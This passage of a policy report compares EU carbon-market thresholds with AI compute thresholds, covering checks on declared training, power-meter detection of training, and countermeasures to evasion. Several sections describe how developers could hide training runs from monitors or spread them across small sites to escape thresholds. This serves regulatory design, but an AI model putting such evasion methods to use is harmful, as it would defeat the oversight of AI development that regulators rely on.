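An inspector could also test a developer's account by rerunning part of the training. Developers save copies of a model at intervals, and they would have to keep these with a record of the data used in between. The inspector would pick an interval, repeat the training from the copy saved at its start on trusted hardware, and check whether the result matched the next copy. The match might not be exact, because of small rounding differences between machines.

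An inspector can detect false records by rerunning a small sample of the computation. Suppose a developer divides its run into 6,000 intervals and 5% of the records are false. If the inspector reruns 60 intervals chosen at random, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will have a false record. This would take 1% of the original run's computation. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is still 10^24 FLOP, so the inspector would need a substantial cluster.

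Rerunning the declared work can confirm that it happened, but not that the developer did nothing else, so it gives only a minimum for the total computation. A developer trying to stay under a threshold has no reason to exaggerate, so a regulator worried about undeclared training needs a maximum. Chip-hours provide one, but it can be far too high if the chips were often idle or serving customers.

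The two checks would work better together. Suppose a cluster could have performed 10^26 operations in three months, and inspectors confirm that declared work accounts for 9 × 10^25. At most 10^25 operations remain unexplained, provided any undeclared work couldn't have run faster at a lower precision. The unexplained share is much larger for real clusters, because training often uses less than half of their peak speed.

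### Listening for training on a power meter

A power meter outside the chips could provide evidence of how they are being used that doesn't pass through the operator's equipment. During training, thousands of chips work in step, drawing more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results. This cycle usually repeats about once a second, and the facility's total power use rises and falls with it. Running finished models for many users normally produces a less regular pattern.

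In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a meter could pick out this rhythm. They simulated a data centre in which one job accounted for 90% of the peak power and eight smaller training or fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The main job was training in some simulations and inference in others. They analysed five-minute power recordings with a sonar technique that can follow a signal as its frequency drifts.

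The method, which follows frequency drift, detected at least 96% of the training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% when the main job was inference. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency found 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

The meter has to be fairly fast, though not unusually so. It should take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. The rhythm would not show up in an ordinary electricity bill, which at best records use every 15 or 30 minutes.

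A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a 1% false-alarm rate per recording would produce about three false alarms a day at a compliant site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined a whole day's recordings into one test with a much stricter limit. This test raised false alarms at 3 of 2,000 simulated compliant sites.

Detection was less reliable when the simulated operator tried to hide the training. In the worst case, the method caught only 27% of five-minute recordings, though over a full day it still caught 87% of the runs. Hiding also made training less efficient, and in a small experiment the most successful approach needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. That experiment used a model with 30 million parameters, about 13,500 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, so the figure for a leading model could be quite different.

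The study used no power data from a real facility. Its simulation of training draws on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference model themselves and haven't checked it against recordings from a working data centre. Some permitted work, such as testing a model on a large batch of questions, might also produce a steady rhythm. For now, an alarm would justify sending an inspector, but it would be weak grounds for a fine.

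Still, the study gives false-alarm rates that can be tested at a real site. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had published such rates for detecting training from power use.

### Detecting training is not measuring it

A power meter that detects training doesn't measure how much computation the training used. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP and one of 5 × 10^25 can show the same pattern of power fluctuations, though only the larger one exceeds the EU threshold. The method suits a rule that bans all training at a site, but a regulator enforcing a FLOP threshold needs to know how much computation was used.

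The length of the signal gives only an upper limit on the compute used. For 78 days on the cluster that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the limit would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, almost three times the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reported for the model. An observer couldn't tell from the rhythm what the chips' utilisation was or exactly how many of them took part.

Energy measurements fill this gap less reliably for computation than for boilers. A gigajoule of natural gas releases almost the same amount of carbon dioxide wherever an operator burns it. Every computing operation also uses energy, but the amount depends on the operation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the most energy-intensive operations on Nvidia's A100 used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive.

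They then calculated how much undeclared computation an inspector could miss with a perfect power meter and the ability to confirm the number format of the declared work. In the worst case, the missed computation is between 0.41 and 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in that format over the same time. The ratio can exceed 1 because undeclared work might use a faster format.

The last column applies each share to the 78-day capacity of Meta's cluster to show roughly what the results mean for a threshold. This assumes that H100s behave like the A100s in the experiment and that the result for one chip holds for a whole site. The researchers tested neither assumption.

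| What the inspector can check | Undeclared work that could escape notice, as a share of capacity | Equivalent for 16,384 H100s over 78 days |
|---|---|---|
| Power and number format: amount shown by experiment | 0.41 | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Power and number format: calculated upper limit | 1.16 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The same, plus rerunning declared work under known operating conditions | up to 0.34 | 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
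| The same, with further assumptions about the undeclared work and the chip's background power use | up to 0.059 | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |

Only the last row is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and it depends on assumptions that an inspector might not be able to justify. By comparison, the operator of a large gas plant has to determine its fuel use to within 1.5%.

Rerunning the declared work lets the inspector measure how much energy it should take. But comparing this with the original run is valid only if the inspector knows how fast the original chips were running, and no reliable way to check this from outside is ready for use. Without such a check, the limit stays at about 1, so rerunning would improve the power-based estimate very little. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna near the chips might detect their speed, but they haven't tested this.

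Even an exact count of the whole site's computation wouldn't show whether a model was over the threshold. A data centre may train several models at once, and the EU adds up each model's computation across all sites and years. The inspector would still need the developer's training records to decide which operations belonged to which model.

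## How each trigger is avoided and what counters it

A plant owner who wants to stay out of the EU ETS has to change whatever the trigger measures. Under the 20 MW threshold, the owner can install less equipment, split the site between companies or spread the equipment over several places. Under an emissions threshold, the owner can burn less fuel, move the work elsewhere, relabel the fuel or report a false figure. AI developers have similar choices with chips and training runs.

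Some of these responses reduce the harm, while others change only the count:

| What the operator does | Effect on the count | Effect on the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Burns less gas | emissions fall | falls by the same amount |
| Installs a 19 MW boiler instead of a 22 MW one | capacity falls below 20 MW | falls only if the new boiler burns less over the year |
| Sells one of two connected boilers to another company | each company may be below 20 MW | none |
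| Moves production to a plant outside the market | covered emissions fall | may not fall at all |
| Trains a smaller model | computation falls | usually falls |
| Builds on a model that someone else trained | new computation falls | may not fall |

Installing a smaller boiler is legal and hardly counts as evasion, but it may not reduce emissions. A factory that needs 100,000 MWh of fuel a year could burn it in a 22 MW boiler at a load factor of 52% or a 19 MW boiler at 60%, and would emit about 20,200 tonnes either way. At 75 euros a tonne, choosing the smaller boiler would avoid allowance costs of 1.5 million euros a year, before counting any free allowances, which is a strong incentive. That incentive should weaken in 2028, when ETS2 starts charging the suppliers of fuel to smaller plants.

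### Dividing a site

The EU has changed its rule on adding up capacity since the market began. The original Annex I, *Categories of activities* (2003), added together the capacities of similar activities that one operator carried out "in the same installation or on the same site". The current annex refers only to the installation, so technical connections matter more and ownership matters less. The difference shows up on a site with two 12 MW boilers:

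| Arrangement | 2003 wording | Current wording |
|---|---|---|
| One company, one steam network | 24 MW | 24 MW |
| One company, no technical connection | 24 MW | 12 MW each |
| Two companies, one steam network | 12 MW each, on a plain reading | 24 MW, if the authority treats the boilers as one installation |

The last case is hard to settle because authorities issue permits to operators. The directive allows a permit for part of an installation, so an authority could treat the two boilers as one 24 MW installation and give each company a permit for its share. Another authority might treat them as two 12 MW installations and leave both out of the market. National authorities draw these boundaries, and the board of the Dutch regulator noted in 2023 that they remain unclear. So the same sale could take a site out of the market in one country but not in another.

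Authorities can respond by looking at who controls the equipment. The directive lets national law treat anyone with decisive economic power over how the plant runs as its operator. Where a country does this, transferring a boiler to a subsidiary that takes instructions from its parent should do little to avoid the trigger. The US reporting programme adds up equipment on adjacent properties under common ownership or control, even if no pipes connect it. But a real sale to an independent energy company would defeat a test based only on control.

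A stricter rule could combine equipment that has either a technical connection or a common controller. That would deal with both kinds of split, but it could also bring in unrelated firms on an industrial estate that share a steam supply for good reasons. Sweden deals with equipment in several places in a more targeted way, by adding up the boiler plants across a whole district heating network.

An owner can use the 3 MW exclusion to avoid the trigger without involving a second company. In the Commission's example of a site with twelve units, the four larger ones add up to 21 MW. If the owner replaced one 4 MW boiler with two 2 MW boilers, the total used to decide whether the site is covered would fall to 17 MW, although the site would still have 37 MW of equipment. This helps the owner only if the whole site drops out, because small units count once a site is covered.

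### What plants near 20 MW have done

If many owners were avoiding the 20 MW threshold, there should be unusually many plants just below it and few just above. There is little published evidence on this, and the carbon market's own records don't help much because they leave out plants that stayed below the threshold.

Bogachev and Venmans (2026), in *The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions*, used pollution registers from France, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, which include many plants too small for the EU ETS. They matched 1,101 covered plants with 1,806 uncovered plants in the same country with similar emissions in 2003–2007, and followed them to 2023. They estimate that the EU ETS reduced emissions at the covered plants by 14% to 22% on average from 2008, and by 41% in 2021–2023.

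However, the study assumes that owners didn't choose which side of the threshold to be on, because the size of an installation is hard to change. This is plausible for 2005, when most of the plants already existed, but less certain for the following 18 years, when some owners must have replaced their boilers. Bogachev and Venmans also matched plants by emissions rather than capacity, so their results can't show whether plants cluster at 19 MW.

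*Estimating the effects of regulation when treated and control firms compete* (Barrows, Calel and colleagues, 2023) develops a method for studying shifts in production between covered and uncovered firms. Bogachev and Venmans report that, in the French results, the market reduced the emissions of uncovered firms by less than 1%. This is good evidence against a large shift of production to uncovered competitors. However, the figure excludes companies with both covered and uncovered plants, since these could move production from one to the other. Excluding them makes the comparison cleaner but removes the firms best placed to avoid the carbon price.

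Some plants leave the market by reducing their capacity. Raude, Mazzarano and Borghesi (2024), in *EU ETS Installation Entries and Exits*, cite a Commission report that 219 installations closed in 2022, including 133 (about 1.5% of all installations in the market) that had reduced their capacity to below 20 MW. Some owners may have wanted to escape the carbon price, but others may have removed an old spare boiler or switched to electricity in a year of very high gas prices. The registry data that Raude and colleagues analysed don't distinguish plants that shrank from plants that shut down.

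This also makes it harder to judge how much the market has cut emissions. Marchioro finds that a significant share of the emission reductions in the EU ETS came from plants leaving the market rather than from uniform cuts. A plant that left by shrinking from 21 MW to 19 MW, rather than by closing, may still emit nearly as much as before.

Free allowances have sometimes given owners a reason to stay in the trading scheme. In *Installation entries and exits in the EU ETS*, Verde, Graf and Jong (2019) studied exits from 2005 to 2013. They found that exits were more frequent in manufacturing sectors with small installations and were concentrated in 2007 and 2012, the last years of two trading periods. They conclude that owners most likely delayed leaving because a plant that closed would lose its free allowances. Some owners near the 20 MW threshold may therefore have had little reason to drop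 below it.

### Avoiding thresholds on output and emissions

The clearest evidence of threshold gaming in the EU ETS comes from cement plants that produced more than they needed to. Under rules that took effect in 2013, a plant whose output fell below half its historical level lost half its free allowances, with further cuts at 25% and 10%. The 2013 allocation depended on 2012 output.

A plant that used to make a million tonnes of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, might have expected to make 480,000 tonnes in 2012. Making another 20,000 tonnes would have let it keep about 380,000 allowances. At roughly 7 euros each, those allowances were worth 2.7 million euros, or more than 130 euros for each extra tonne of clinker, well above the cost of making it.

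In *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*, Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2014) examined 246 clinker plants to see whether owners responded to this incentive. They estimate that the thresholds, which were meant to stop the EU from giving too many allowances to idle plants, led to 6.4 million tonnes of excess clinker in 2012, or 5% of EU output.

The EU later made the adjustment more gradual. Since 2021, it has changed a plant's free allocation when average output over two years differs by more than 15% from the historical level. Owners can still gain by crossing a boundary, but they no longer lose half their allowances at a single point.

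The emissions limits for excluding small plants show less sign of gaming. The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025) reports that 15 countries excluded 621 installations in 2024, and only four re-entered because they had exceeded a limit. The excluded plants emitted about 5,600 tonnes each on average, so most probably didn't need to hold down their output to stay below 25,000 tonnes.

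An operator can also reduce its reported emissions by relabelling fuel or falsifying records. For example, a false certificate that fossil diesel is a biofuel would lower reported emissions without changing actual emissions. In 2024, authorities rejected 37 emissions reports that verifiers had already approved, and penalised 31 of the 8,704 installations for surrendering too few allowances. These low numbers include only the problems that authorities found. Sweden analysed 5% of its reports in detail, while several other countries analysed all of theirs.

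### Staying below a training threshold

A developer can stay below a training threshold by using less computation, which normally produces a less capable model. But the EU's systemic-risk duties all begin at 10^25 FLOP, so a developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10^25 has a good reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^24, where it would avoid those duties and lose almost no capability. Duties that increased in several steps would weaken this incentive.

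Dividing a training run between subsidiaries doesn't lower the total compute, because the thresholds apply to the model. California also counts affiliated companies' revenue when it applies its $500 million revenue threshold, so a large firm can't avoid the heavier duties by training through a small subsidiary.

Developers can also reach a given capability with a lower count. *Beyond Training* lists four categories that Pistillo and Villalobos identified:

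- fine-tuning a smaller existing model;
- reusing components of existing models;
- expanding an existing model;
- using more computation when the model runs.

Developers also use these methods for ordinary commercial reasons, since training everything from scratch is expensive. So a regulator can't assume that a developer with a low count is evading the rule.

The first three categories involve building on earlier computation. The EU rules leave a gap when one company builds on another's model, because the second company usually becomes a provider only if it adds more than a third as much computation as the original model used.

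The EU could close that gap by making every company count the original model's computation. But a small firm that spent an afternoon adapting a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would then have the same duties as the original developer. A better counter is to test what a suspicious model can do and designate it if necessary, although officials first have to find it. Capability tests also help with the fourth category, which recounting training computation cannot fix.

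### Training spread over several sites

Training methods that need less communication between chips let developers spread a run over distant sites. Cluster thresholds depend on the link between the size of a site and the size of a run, which these methods weaken.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from simulations that a well-funded developer could exceed existing and proposed training thresholds using only sites too small to meet any proposed cluster threshold. The largest published training run of this kind used about a twentieth of the computation in the EU threshold, so the conclusion depends on extrapolation. Still, a regulator that waited for a full-scale run would be too late to prevent it.

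One remedy is to count all chips under common control, wherever they are. The total would have to include rented chips, since a developer can control a lot of computing capacity without owning any. Honest companies would then gain nothing by splitting a cluster, but a dishonest one could hide its control behind other firms. Rahman compares splitting a cluster to financial structuring, in which people divide transactions to avoid reports to the authorities. In the United States, dividing a cash payment for that purpose is itself an offence. A similar rule for chips would let prosecutors act against deliberate splitting even if every site was below the threshold.

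Chip tracking is more useful against hidden ownership. Distributed training is less efficient, so it needs more chips in total than the same run in one cluster. The more chips a registry covers, the harder it is to gather enough unregistered ones. The weak point is the chips that companies bought before the registry existed. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects tracking new production to be considerably easier than finding chips already sold, and warns that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. That is a good reason to start a registry early, even before governments decide what limits to impose.

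A limit on memory would make small sites less useful for training large models. Rahman recommends monitoring any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its chips, the amount on 16 H100s, even if its computing speed is below the threshold. Rahman estimates this would raise the cost of an illicit run of 10^25 FLOP by roughly half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The cost increase alone might not deter a government. The extra sites probably matter more, because each one needs equipment, electricity and staff.

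More staff also means more potential whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial misconduct between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties, and protects them from retaliation. The Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would apply a similar approach to violations of chip export rules. Rahman suggests extending the idea to unauthorised training. A reward scheme could start immediately because it needs no new hardware, but it would reach few people inside a secret programme run by a foreign government.

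Rahman rates the main countermeasures as follows:

| Countermeasure | Effect on companies and other non-state groups | Effect on governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower rewards | high | low | very low |
| Memory limit | medium | medium | low |
| Short-notice inspections | medium | medium | low |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | high | low | extreme |
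| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | medium |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Rahman recommends the first four measures together because a memory limit that forces a developer to use more sites also creates more opportunities for inspectors and whistleblowers. Inspections have a precedent in New START, a nuclear arms treaty that allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year. Finding one undeclared computing site could lead inspectors to the rest.

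Governments could also lower the size at which a cluster needs monitoring. Barnett considers this a fallback if a memory limit isn't enough, because tracking smaller clusters would be harder and more intrusive.

### Whether two triggers close the gaps

Capacity and throughput triggers have different weaknesses, so using both should catch more than either one alone. That depends on how the rule combines them. If an operation is covered when it exceeds either threshold, coverage grows. If it has to exceed both, coverage shrinks, which may suit a regulator who mainly wants to spare small emitters. The table applies a 20 MW threshold, counted as the EU counts it, and a 25,000-tonne threshold to four gas-burning operations:

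| Operation | Over 20 MW | At least 25,000 tonnes | Covered if either is enough | Covered if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW backup boiler, 4,000 tonnes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 15 MW factory boiler, 26,000 tonnes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Thirteen 2.9 MW boilers, 40,000 tonnes together | no | yes | yes | no |
| Two 12 MW boilers that the authority treats as separate installations, 14,000 tonnes each | no | no | no | no |

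Adding an emissions threshold covers the factory boiler and closes the gap left by the 3 MW exclusion. It does not cover the divided site, which emits 28,000 tonnes in total, because both thresholds use the same boundary. Covering that site would require a better aggregation rule.

Cluster and training thresholds complement each other better because they use different boundaries. A cluster threshold applies to a place and a training threshold to a model:

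| | Developer reports the run honestly | Developer hides the run |
|---|---|---|
| One large cluster | training threshold applies | cluster threshold reveals the site |
| Many small sites | training threshold applies | neither threshold reveals the run |

Spreading a training run across smaller clusters doesn't avoid a training threshold if the developer reports honestly, and a run that needs a large registered cluster is difficult to hide. A developer that both spreads the run and hides it can escape both triggers. The case for combining the triggers is therefore strong for honest companies and careless cheats, but weak for a determined, well-funded evader. Chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections are meant to catch that kind of evader.

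The pair also misses dangerous models that need little computation. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a capability that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take about 10^23 at the slower rate and less than 3 × 10^20 at the faster one. Eventually, a developer could train a dangerous model on a few chips and stay under both thresholds without hiding anything.

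### What wider coverage costs small operators

Small operators would pay much of the cost of closing these gaps. In 2024, 4,872 of the 8,704 installations in the EU ETS emitted less than 25,000 tonnes, according to the European Commission. Some countries charged nothing for a permit, while others charged from 19 euros in Poland to 9,301 euros in Northern Ireland. Denmark also charged an annual fee of 6,874 euros, which is 2.75 euros a tonne for a plant emitting 2,500 tonnes but less than a cent a tonne for one emitting a million.

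A second trigger needn't add much paperwork if officials use capacity to decide whose emissions to check. A gas plant below about 14 MW can't emit 25,000 tonnes even if it runs all year. Officials could ask only gas plants between 14 MW and 20 MW for their fuel bills, as long as they counted units under 3 MW toward each plant's capacity. This group would include the factory's 15 MW boiler but not thousands of smaller ones. Coal plants would need a lower starting point because coal emits more carbon dioxide per unit of energy.

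Small users of AI chips are harder to protect because the proposed limits are already low and chips keep improving. A laboratory with two eight-chip H200 servers would be exactly at the treaty's speed limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which would not trigger monitoring, but the servers' combined 2,256 gigabytes of memory would be well above the proposed memory limit. A single server with eight B200s would exceed both limits. Counting all chips under common control together would also bring a university under monitoring if its departments each owned one older server.

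A regulator could reduce the burden by requiring less of small owners. A university laboratory with two servers might only have to register its chips and report any sale, while the owner of a large cluster would also have to accept inspections and keep records of its training runs. Registration would still help officials find missing chips, and the laboratory wouldn't need to open its research to inspectors.
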